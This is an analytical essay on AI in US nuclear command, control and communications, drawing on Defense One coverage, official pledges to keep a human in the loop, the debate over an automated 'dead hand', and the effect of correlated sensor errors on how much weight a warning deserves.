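# Defense One on AI in nuclear command and control and on strategic stability

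## Defense One and how nuclear command works

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and networks that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, only the president can order the use of a nuclear weapon. Much of the US equipment dates from the Cold War, and the Pentagon is now replacing it. Officers, officials and outside analysts disagree about how much artificial intelligence should go into the replacement. Many of them read Defense One, a US news site on defence policy and technology.

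### The publication and its coverage

Defense One launched in 2013 under the publisher David Bradley's Atlantic Media. It belongs to GovExec, which publishes news for people who work in and around government. The private-equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners took control of GovExec around 2020, according to MediaPost's *Atlantic Media's Government Executive Media Group Sells Controlling Stake*.

Defense One's intended readership has stayed much the same. At the launch, Government Executive (2013) listed defence leaders, members of Congress and their staffs, contractors and think-tank analysts. GovExec, the owner, later reported that 77% of the audience was in the executive branch, Congress and the military (*Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney*, 2021), and claimed well over a million page views a month (*Ten Years of Defense One*, 2023).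 These are the publisher's own figures, and the anniversary article closes with a pitch to sponsors. In the same article, Kevin Baron, then the executive editor, says that John Allen, a former commander of the war in Afghanistan, told him that when President Obama asked what to do about Islamic State, Allen handed over a printout of his own Defense One op-ed.

Allen's piece was commentary, which Defense One publishes under Ideas, separately from news sections such as Policy, Threats, and Science & Tech. Under the site's *Writers' Guidelines*, a contributor must be clearly qualified to speak on the topic and should write 800 to 1,000 words that argue for recommendations to defence leaders. The site pays freelancers only for original reporting. A claim about nuclear command in an Ideas article therefore rests on its author's own authority, while a news story normally attributes such a claim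 to an official or a document that readers can assess.

Patrick Tucker, Defense One's science and technology editor, is the site's main writer on AI. Tucker was deputy editor of *The Futurist* for nine years, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, and wrote *The Naked Future* (2014), about a world that anticipates people's moves. Tucker has recently written more about the battlefield, including an April story in Defense One's *Science & Tech* (2026) feed about Russian soldiers who surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots.

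Defense One has written a good deal about nuclear weapons and military AI, but mostly as separate subjects. Two of its nuclear listings from 2022 contain 27 different headlines, fifteen in the news sections and twelve in Ideas, about Russian threats over Ukraine, China's arsenal, the Iran talks and the budget. A listing of its AI stories from spring 2026 contains nineteen, none of them in Ideas. Most are about drones, spy agencies, hackers and the Pentagon's purchases of commercial models, and one is about what the Claude chatbot "really does" for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. No headline in these listings, or in others from 2024 and late 2025, mentions both AI and nuclear command, and none is from the D Brief, the site's newsletter. The listings cover only part of an archive that goes back to 2013, and a headline reveals little about what else an article mentions,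 so Defense One may well have published on the subject elsewhere.

In that slice, Defense One comes closest to the subject in *Why New Technology Is Making Nuclear Arms Control Harder* (2022), a reported story published that March as part of a three-part special report. The story does not mention AI, though it does mention "object-finding software" for spotting mobile missile launchers. It is useful here mainly because it describes nuclear command as a network of satellites, sensors and computers under constant upgrade. Werner Dahm, then chair of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, predicted in 2016 that future nuclear weapons would have some connection to the rest of the warfighting system. The Air Force later studied how far anyone could trust nuclear weapons on a network, but never released the results. The study is directly relevant to AI because software can affect only the systems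 it can reach.

### From warning to launch

The United States built its nuclear command system piece by piece, without an overall design. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Cortino and Murphy (2026) trace the system to a line of 57 radar stations that the United States and Canada built around the Arctic in the 1950s to spot Soviet bombers. In 1957, the year the line was finished, the Soviet Union produced an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which those radars could not detect. Missile-warning radars followed in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s. The last major upgrade came in the 1980s. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components in the system, while Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite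 an estimate of more than 200 systems. The gap probably comes from different definitions of what belongs to nuclear command, since most of these systems also support conventional forces.

The chain from warning to launch begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's burning rocket motor, within minutes of liftoff. Once the motor burns out, the missile coasts through space, and ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track it.

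The next step is assessment, in which officers have to establish what the object is, where it is heading and how sure they are. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, has been responsible for early warning of an attack on North America since 1957. Computers already do much of the sorting and tracking, but people judge whether a set of tracks amounts to an attack.

That judgement goes to the president and the president's advisers. The National Military Command Center, inside the Pentagon, supports the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, supplies the options. Planners prepare these in advance, and a president in a crisis chooses among them, with little time to devise another. Advisers may be consulted and may object, but none of them can veto the president's decision.

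If the president orders a strike, the order travels as an Emergency Action Message. STRATCOM's operations centre in Omaha can send it to missile silos, bombers and submarines, and command aircraft can relay orders if an attack has destroyed the centres on the ground. Crews must confirm that the message is genuine before they launch. In a remark that Saltini and colleagues quote, General Anthony Cotton, as commander of STRATCOM, said the system's purpose is to tell the forces when to fire, assure them that the order is real, and tell them when to stop.

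A nuclear command system must always carry out a president's order, even after an attack has destroyed part of the system, and must never allow a launch the president did not order. Engineers call this the "always/never" requirement, and it applies to every link in the chain of command. The two halves conflict, because a backup route that makes an order more likely to get through also gives an error or an intruder another way in. The same trade-off applies to any AI added to the chain.

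### How many minutes the president has

An ICBM can reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. Satellites need the first few minutes to detect the launch, and radar tracking, assessment and the call to the president take more time. The president then has to decide early enough for the order to reach the crews and the missiles to leave their silos before the incoming warheads arrive.

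Published estimates of that remainder vary widely. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* gives "at best tens of minutes", and possibly far less, after the military has positively identified the threat. For a missile with a thirty-minute flight, that upper figure is generous because identification has already used up part of the flight. *Can AI Wage War?*, a short news item, reports a figure of roughly six minutes from two defence experts who wanted machines to take over the chain of command. They also argued that the time had fallen from hours during the Cold War.

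The six-minute figure deserves some caution because it came from people arguing for automation. The comparison with the Cold War is also misleading. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* recounts that radar stations across the far north were once meant to give a president an hour or more of warning, but that was warning of bombers, which are slow and can be recalled. Most of the lost warning time had disappeared by the late 1950s, when missiles cut the flight time to under thirty minutes.

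The deadline is tightest for silo-based missiles. Defense One explained in 2022 that an adversary knows where American silos are, so a president who wants to use those missiles before they are destroyed must decide within minutes of the warning. Orders to bombers and submarines can wait a bit longer. The argument that nuclear decisions need machine speed therefore applies mostly to silo-based missiles. A president willing to absorb a first strike and retaliate from submarines would have less need for that speed.

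### Why satellite and radar should agree

American officers use a safeguard called dual phenomenology to avoid acting on a false warning. Before they report an attack with high confidence, they look for agreement between two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while radars send out radio waves and detect those that bounce off the missile. A glint of sunlight can resemble a rocket plume in satellite data, but it produces no radar echo, and a fault at a radar station doesn't affect the satellite. Two independent errors that indicate the same attack at the same moment are much less likely than a single error.

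On the public evidence, dual phenomenology is best read as a standard for how much confidence officers place in a warning. People often describe it as a stricter rule that both sensors must confirm an attack. Cortino and Murphy, however, write that radar tracking reinforces the satellite data, and they mention no requirement that both agree before anyone may act. Dual phenomenology does not limit the president's legal power to order a launch on weaker evidence.

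Agreement between satellite and radar also takes time, because a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine readings from several sensors so that officers get fewer false alarms and quicker confirmation. If a single model processes both the satellite and the radar data, however, one flaw in that model can distort both at once, and officers would no longer have two independent readings even though both sensors were still working.

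### Three kinds of software under one name

Arguments about "AI in nuclear command" often group together technologies that fail in different ways. The oldest is fixed-rule automation, in which a programmer writes down the conditions and the machine applies them. In a simplified example, an alert sounds whenever an infrared signal stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds. The United States connected its air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks in the 1950s, and early-warning systems still use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Engineers can read such rules and test them line by line, but the danger is a situation that no programmer foresaw.

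Machine learning replaces written rules with patterns that software extracts from examples. A classifier might be trained on thousands of sensor recordings and then estimate the probability that each new one shows a missile. It can pick up regularities that nobody could write down, but its accuracy depends on how closely a new recording resembles those it was trained on. No recordings of a large nuclear attack exist, so the training data would have to come from missile tests and simulations. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, regards some of the risks as inherent in machine learning, which means that better engineering alone would not remove them.

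Language models, the technology behind chatbots, work on text and could condense a stack of intelligence reports, answer an adviser's question or draft a comparison of the president's options. Their typical error is a fluent but false statement, which is hard to catch when the reader has six minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists such "hallucinations" among the hazards. It forecasts that AI will first play a larger role in early-warning sensors and in decision-support tools, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options for a human decision-maker.

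The table shows where each could plausibly enter the chain. An entry does not mean that the United States has installed such a system.

| Step | Fixed rules | Machine learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alerts when a signal crosses a threshold | Telling rocket plumes from other heat sources | Little obvious use |
| Assessment | Calculating a missile's path | Separating warheads from decoys; fusing sensor data | Summarising intelligence reports |
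| Advice | Retrieving prepared plans | Re-ranking targets as information changes | Drafting and comparing options |
| Decision | The president decides | The president decides | The president decides |
| Order | Encoding and checking messages | Finding a route through a damaged network | Little obvious use |
| Launch | Code checks and safety locks | Predicting equipment faults beforehand | Little obvious use |

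It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this already exists. Saltini and colleagues think the integration of cutting-edge AI is highly likely to be under way, and they cite agreements that let US nuclear laboratories and the Energy Department test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those agreements show that government scientists are testing language models on nuclear questions, but they are weak evidence about the warning and command network, which different organisations run under much stricter requirements.

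AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside the formal chain of command. CSIS's *Left of Launch* identifies uses in security, intelligence and warning, modelling and data analysis, and maintenance, all of them well before any launch order. The War Zone reported that the military already uses AI tools to help process intelligence and monitor domestic airspace. If a classifier in an ordinary intelligence office mislabels a convoy of trucks as mobile missile launchers, the error could pass through a report into a briefing, and a president may enter a crisis already believing that an adversary is preparing to strike. This could happen even if every person and procedure in the formal chain worked as intended.

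## What the United States means by a human in the loop

Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023) reports the American promise to keep people in charge of nuclear use, which was part of a declaration on military AI that Washington wanted other governments to join. A senior State Department official told reporters that any state signing it would agree to involve humans in any potential use of nuclear weapons. The commitment would have no legal force.

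Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that a draft of the declaration asked governments to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. (Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.) Lawfare attributes the omission to signatories that did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Defense One accurately reported what officials were offering in February 2023, but a reader who relies on the story now would credit many governments with a promise they never made. Washington's own documents are the better source for the American position.

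### The pledges, from 2022 to 2026

The fullest pledge is one sentence in the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The Pentagon promises that "in all cases" it will keep a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

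In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*, former officials Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi described where the human-in-the-loop sentence came from. The National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, had recommended in 2021 that the government restrict AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a pledge that year. He remembers that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would hand such a decision to a machine. He thinks the sentence may have got in because they had bigger things to worry about. The drafters put it in a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised use. It does not mention AI, so it applies to automation of any kind.

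General Cotton put it more plainly at a briefing for reporters on 13 August 2024, saying that visitors to STRATCOM would not find a WOPR, the computer that controls nuclear launches in the 1983 film *WarGames*. The Washington Times (2024) opened its report with a stronger claim, that US strategic forces prohibit the use of AI to authorise nuclear operations. Cotton's quoted words describe only what the command does not have and what adversaries would be unwise to build, not a prohibition. That November, after a speech in favour of AI decision aids had caused some alarm, Cotton went further and said that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024).

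In October 2024 the White House turned the pledge into an instruction to federal agencies. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes that month's national security memorandum as an explicit prohibition. The framework released with the memorandum bars agencies from using AI to remove the human from the informing and executing actions listed in the 2022 review. But a later president can withdraw a memorandum, and Lin notes that the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

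Congress has addressed the subject in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. By Vaddi's account, lawmakers encouraged machine learning for jobs such as combining sensor data, directed the Pentagon to ensure that AI adds no risk to strategic forces, and restated the need for a human in the loop. They also referred to "positive human actions" in carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Vaddi thinks this phrase applies beyond the president, so a theatre commander to whom a president had delegated a decision would also have to act. This is one former official's interpretation, which a court or a later Pentagon lawyer might not share. Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, considers it essential but not sufficient for Congress to write human oversight into law.

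The Trump administration has kept at least the core of the pledge. According to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the position had not changed, that no decision to use nuclear weapons could be made without a human in the loop, and that nobody was considering giving the decision to AI. This assurance covers the decision but not the work that informs it, so it doesn't show whether the administration still accepts the broader 2022 wording. Vaddi was paraphrasing, however, and the spokesperson may have said more.

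### How far the 2022 wording reaches

"Executing" covers the steps after the president decides: encoding the order, sending it, authenticating it and launching. "Informing" covers the steps before the decision, which should include judging whether radar tracks show an attack and preparing the options. Lin thinks it is unclear whether promises to keep a human in the loop extend to the assessment of early warning. The American wording is better read as including it, since few actions could be more critical to informing a president than reporting that missiles are on their way. But the Pentagon has published no list of critical actions, and it promises only "a human", without specifying what that person must know or how much time they must have.

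The sentence applies "in all cases," but even people who helped produce it read it more narrowly. McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" a garbled and "profoundly wrong" version of the idea, and wants a firm line only around the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Once weapons are flying, McGuire expects delegated decisions and perhaps AI involvement in further strikes.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not settle what the United States means by a human in the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but nobody has defined "appropriate". It also covers weapons, not warning computers that might misread a radar track. The directive does not ban full autonomy, and McGuire explains the policy as a product of American opposition to such bans.

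The directive would matter more after a launch order. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike their targets without further approval. The United States has no nuclear delivery system like that. McGuire would be comfortable with a firm rule against one, but 3000.09 contains no such rule.

### Three cases

Every pledge excludes a machine that launches by itself. The 2022 sentence is best read as excluding even a machine that fires after the president's death. Such a machine would not be carrying out one of the "decisions by the President" that the sentence mentions, but the sentence applies "in all cases", and only the president can order nuclear use.

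Software might combine satellite and radar data and report an attack with high confidence, and the president might approve a strike because nobody has time to check. Lin uses a similar example to show how little "in the loop" guarantees. Even if no people are involved between the sensors and the recommendation, the process technically satisfies the phrase because a human makes the final choice, yet that human knows only what the system has supplied. Lin's conclusion is slightly too strong for the 2022 wording, because the Pentagon would break its promise about "informing" if no person took part in the assessment. But it could fix this very easily by having one officer click "confirm" at the end of the process, and the president would be no safer from a mistake.

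A false alarm in November 1979 suggests what that officer would need. Someone had loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer. A realistic training tape reproduces the sensor data of a real attack, so Lin argues that an AI working from all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported one. Catching the error took somebody who could look beyond the sensors. Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who talk about a human in the loop tend to picture Stanislav Petrov. Petrov was the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of five incoming missiles to be false. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) adds that he was in charge of the detection system that night. A president who hears a single machine-made conclusion over the phone is in a much worse position to doubt it than Petrov was.

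The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that specialists at workshops made much the same distinction. Presenters were less concerned about AI output that people can validate without time pressure than about output that supports a rapid decision and that nobody can validate.

An AI that only chooses the route for an authenticated order has no part in deciding whether to fire. Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to help with routing so that orders arrive as quickly and securely as possible, according to The War Zone. The sensible reading of the 2022 pledge is that it requires only the officers who send the order and the crews who authenticate it and launch. A strict reading could also require a person to approve the routing, because delivering the order is critical to executing the decision, but having someone approve every hop through a damaged network would defeat the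 purpose of the software.

The same officials allowed a looser standard when they said that humans must be "in or at least on the loop". A person on the loop watches and can step in, but the machine can act without approval. That may be acceptable for routing messages, where the main danger is that one arrives late or gets lost. Applying it to attack assessment would seriously weaken human control.

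| Pledge | A machine launches by itself | The president acts on an AI assessment nobody can check | An AI routes an authenticated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Ruled out | Ruled out only if no person takes part in the assessment | Allowed if people send and authenticate it |
| Cotton, August 2024 | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
| October 2024 memorandum | Ruled out | Same as 2022 | Same as 2022 |
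| Defence authorisation act, as Vaddi describes it | Ruled out | Probably allowed, if AI adds no risk | Allowed if people carry out the launch |
| Pentagon spokesperson, as Vaddi reports | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |

The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is one of the narrower pledges. Official promises are weakest in the dangerous middle column.

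### From "in the loop" to meaningful control

Lin prefers "meaningful human control". The phrase has no hard definition either, as Lin concedes, but it directs attention to what the human is supposed to be doing. Lin's criteria for judging a particular use of AI are more practical. The risk is lower when:

- mistakes have minor consequences;
- industry already does something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
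- someone can compare the output with a known truth;
- the rest of the system works without the AI;
- a separate mechanism can contain a failure.

Message routing does fairly well on these criteria, despite the high stakes, because commercial networks do comparable work and engineers can check whether a message arrived. An attack assessment delivered in minutes does badly on nearly all of them. It may also depend on an adversary's intent, which Lin considers inherently risky to ask an AI to judge.

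Shanahan is more worried that leaders will not know AI has shaped what they are reading, perhaps through intelligence software outside the formal chain of command. In a real crisis, they may have no time to ask how an assessment was made. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and wants studies of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. A disclosure rule is modest, but an auditor can check whether staff followed it more easily than whether human involvement was "meaningful". Shanahan is equally wary of officers dismissing a machine's correct output on gut instinct.

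The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn human launch authority from a broad principle into operational safeguards. But Lin expects little from such agreements, because even an inspector standing beside a computer cannot tell what it is doing without viewing its code, and a government could disguise the code's purpose. If Lin is right, the United States would have to bind itself. Unlike the American pledges, a useful rule would list the critical actions, give the people who perform them a source of information that does not pass through the AI, and set a minimum time for review.

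The machine may also become better than the person. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, compared nuclear intelligence work to driving and said a Waymo robotaxi was already preferable to an average human driver. Vaddi accepted much of this for analysis but not for the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a political judgement about what a war is for and what would follow it. Vaddi said that a computer could have executed a nuclear war plan long before modern AI, but that the United States chose a system that leaves the decision to a person.

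### The argument for an American dead hand

In a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, a national-security site, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States instead needs a dead hand, a system that can order or enable retaliation when an attack has killed the leadership or cut it off.

They start from the idea that deterrence depends on convincing an adversary that the United States has an "assured ability to detect, decide, and direct a second strike", a phrase quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Few nuclear strategists would object to that idea.

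Their next premise is that new technology has shortened the time a president has to order a reply after an attack is detected. This is conceded even in the article against AI launch authority that Reader Supported News carried, but most of the shortening happened in the 1950s, and American deterrence has worked under a short deadline ever since.

Their weakest step is to infer from this that the United States may be unable to strike back if the window shrinks further. The US Department of Defense stated in the 2022 review that American forces can withstand an initial attack, that the country does not rely on launching while under attack, and that the most plausible scenarios leave time for full deliberation. McGuire points to extensive planning and redundancy in case an attack kills the president. But these replies depend on enough submarines staying hidden, and McGuire doubts that anyone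 can count on that over the next five to ten years.

The last premise is that an AI deciding at computer speed would be a reliable backstop. Speed does not help against an error like the 1979 training tape, and it removes the minutes in which somebody might notice the error. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add the risk of hacking and warn that a machine-learning system would be harder to understand than the rule-based system the Soviet Union built.

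The Soviet system Perimeter is the usual precedent, but accounts of it conflict. Schwartz and Horowitz say it monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the top leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official. In their account a person still made the final choice, so Perimeter was an extreme form of delegation. The Washington Times says the system can launch missiles automatically once sensors detect a strike and commanders are dead or incapacitated, and that it is probably still in use.

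McGuire says Russia has such a system because its leaders do not trust their own people to carry out the order. That motive fits an automatic launcher better than one that depends on a junior officer. It also gives the United States little reason to copy Russia, since American commanders are highly confident that their crews would obey.

Schwartz and Horowitz nonetheless found that automation could have an ugly use. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be irrational. A leader who hands the decision to a machine may seem unable to back down. To test this, they surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Randomly chosen respondents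 read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and the rest read that humans were in control.

Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to favour backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. This doesn't fit the theory well, because it holds that automated threats work by being more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians favoured backing down because they were less sure of their estimates. The sample is also small, and if the two groups of politicians were about equal, nine points is roughly five people in each. Respondents also had to assume the machine existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy that it was not bluffing.

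The experiment supports Lowther and McGiffin less than it might seem to, because it concerns an aggressor trying to make an implausible threat credible. Few adversaries would doubt America's will to retaliate after a nuclear attack on Washington, but they might doubt its ability to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz, who oppose automated launch for any NATO country, would address that doubt by making nuclear forces better able to survive a first strike.

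## AI in early warning and decision support

American officials who want more AI in nuclear command mostly want it to help detect an attack, carry messages and prepare advice before the president decides. Defense One's headlines barely mention this. Its late 2025 story on the confirmation hearing of Richard Correll, who now commands STRATCOM, has a headline about President Trump's interest in nuclear testing. In an older story, the heads of STRATCOM and Space Command warn about the speed of China's nuclear and space programmes. The officials' own speeches and a formal debate at a Washington think tank set out the case in much more detail.

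### The case for AI

General Cotton made the best-known official case for AI in decision support in October 2024, in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* to military IT specialists in Omaha (Cotton, 2024). He said that STRATCOM was developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI, so that leaders could respond to complex situations in time, but he gave no example of such a tool. Much of the speech is about more routine problems. Agencies keep data in incompatible formats, staff still retype it by hand, and new software waits a long time for permission to run on military networks. Fixing those problems would speed up warning and advice even without AI.

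Cotton also asked for research into errors that cascade from one AI model to the next, unexpected behaviour, and AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly. He insisted on "a human decision in the loop", but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) misquoted him as wanting the human there "to maximize the adoption of these capabilities". In STRATCOM's transcript, the sentence ends at "loop", and the words about adoption begin the next sentence, which is about handling data better. The transcript makes better sense, and in it human control is a limit on AI rather than a way to speed up its adoption.

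Some Air Force and Space Force officers want to use AI more narrowly, to choose message routes. A launch order can travel over several cable, radio and satellite links, and an attack may have cut some of them. Software that tracks which links still work could find a route faster than a technician could. Someone would have to decide beforehand how much speed to give up for a more secure route. The software would also need protection, because an intruder who could fake a link's status might make it send the order over a broken link. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same panel that data on cybersecurity trends and adversaries' activity could also help decision-makers. The War Zone interpreted the remark as a hint that AI could help defend the network.

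In the *PONI Live Debate* at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in January 2025, Sarah Mineiro, a consultant who used to work at the Pentagon, supported using AI across almost all of NC3, except in a system that could release nuclear weapons with no human watching. She admitted that her position was probably a little exaggerated for the occasion.

Mineiro pointed out that AI already plays a part in nuclear command and control, in the design of computer chips and the processing of missile-warning signals. This is true, but it depends on the very broad definition Mineiro took from US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations towards goals that humans set. Some decades-old tracking software might qualify, and its long service would be little evidence of whether a neural network is fit for the same job.

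The more important argument is that if machines identify incoming objects and calculate their paths faster, the president has more of the missile's flight time left to decide. Mineiro also wanted to use AI for modelling, exercises and war games, which are the least risky of these uses because planners can spend months checking the results.

Mineiro ruled out more uses of AI later in the debate. She did not expect generative AI to help write the response to an attack, and she thought AI became less appropriate as the process moved towards a counterstrike. She was arguably more cautious on this point than Cotton, whose tools are meant for leaders during a crisis.

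Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, would apply AI to a harder problem, helping officials understand "escalation pathways". This means modelling how an adversary would probably respond to each American move, while people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. In peacetime, this could reveal responses that planners had overlooked. In a crisis, officials would rely on the kind of estimate of an adversary's intent that Lin considers inherently risky, with no record of past nuclear wars to check it against.

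### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who argued the other side at CSIS, thought AI would fail in a nuclear crisis because engineers lack both the training data and a way to test a model in the conditions it would face. Self-driving cars improved because their makers tested them on the roads where they would operate and accepted some accidents, but nuclear command systems cannot be improved through real-world trials that risk accidents.

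Scharre's flat claim that AI can't respond flexibly to new conditions has become dated, because models are now much better at unfamiliar problems. But a warning officer needs to know how often a model errs during a real attack, and there are no real attacks to measure that on, however capable the model is.

Scharre's best evidence about human operators was the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The operators were nominally in control but did not understand what the automation was doing. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University replied that people have a frightening record of their own. In 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without noticing. Andrews suggested an automated reminder might have helped, and Scharre agreed that such simple checks could be useful.

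The two debaters therefore disagreed less than the motion implied. Scharre accepted computer vision that finds mobile missile launchers, because its answers are either right or wrong and analysts have good data. He called a system that predicts a surprise attack "a terrible application". They disagreed mainly about the minutes after a launch, when software has to classify incoming objects. Missile tests provide some data for this, but they don't look much like hundreds of warheads and decoys arriving together.

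Heather Williams, who chaired the debate, asked Mineiro whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to a bad decision. Mineiro said they would not always be able to.

### How far the United States has gone

Seventeen months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in the Pentagon's nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The nuclear progress they mentioned was in NC3 cybersecurity. They also noted that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran.

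The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes a more urgent situation, in which integration is under way without the safety frameworks. The two accounts are compatible, since integration can be under way, as Mineiro's examples suggest, and still be a low priority for the Pentagon. Correll says the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*.

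### What one alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 suspicious events is a real attack, and that a hypothetical sensor catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events.

Out of 10 million events, 1,000 would be attacks and 9,999,000 would be harmless. The sensor would flag 990 of the attacks and 9,999 of the harmless events, so an officer who sees one alarm should put the chance of an attack at 990 out of 10,989, or about 9%. The sensor is rarely wrong, but harmless events are so common that false alarms outnumber detected attacks by about ten to one.

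A second sensor with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm about 980 of the 990 attacks and only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. When both sensors flag an event, the chance that it is an attack rises to about 99%. This arithmetic underlies the American preference for agreement between satellite and radar. The drawback is small, since a rule that required both would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

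How much the second reading helps depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes, as it might if a single AI model handled both feeds. The table shows the effect of changing only how often mistakes are repeated, with the other numbers fixed.

| Share of first-sensor false alarms that the second reading repeats | Chance of a real attack when both agree |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (fully independent) | 99% |
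| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

Even if the shared model repeats only one false alarm in ten, the officer's confidence should fall from 99% to about 50%. The officer would see two sensors in agreement in both cases. A buyer who tested the model on each feed separately would find it excellent and miss the problem.

An officer's prior estimate of the chance of an attack matters as much as the sensors. In a severe crisis, an officer might assume that 1 in 100 suspicious events is an attack. A single alarm from the same sensor would then imply a 91% chance of attack instead of 9%. False alarms are therefore most convincing when leaders already expect a war.

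### What people knew in 1979 and 1983

In November 1979, a training tape made NORAD's computers show a large Soviet attack. The radars and satellites had detected nothing, and officers could find that out within minutes by checking with the sensor sites directly. Software confined to the faulty computer would not have had this second source of information.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 occurred because satellite sensors registered sunlight passing through clouds as missiles, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new and not well tested. As in the example above, he had reasons to lower both the starting odds of an attack and his trust in the sensor.

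Programmers could write Petrov's reasoning into software, for instance by having it discount warnings of very small attacks. But that might be a bad rule today, when governments worry about an adversary using a handful of nuclear weapons. Petrov's contribution was judging that the rule applied that night. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol. A more obedient officer could have passed the warning on, so this one case is weak evidence that a human in the loop will catch the next error.

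An article on War on the Rocks considers an algorithm that could produce convincing evidence that an alert is false, giving commanders reason to hold back. This is one of the more attractive uses of AI in warning, because even if the algorithm made its worst mistake and dismissed a real attack, a country with surviving submarines could still retaliate. However, an enemy would try hard to trigger that mistake, and commanders who rely on silo-based missiles would probably not accept the risk.

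### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. Participants who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Because the participants were untrained and had nothing at stake, the results can't be used to predict how often a trained warning officer would make the same mistake. They suggest, however, that a short introductory course on AI could leave officers more prone to automation bias than no course.

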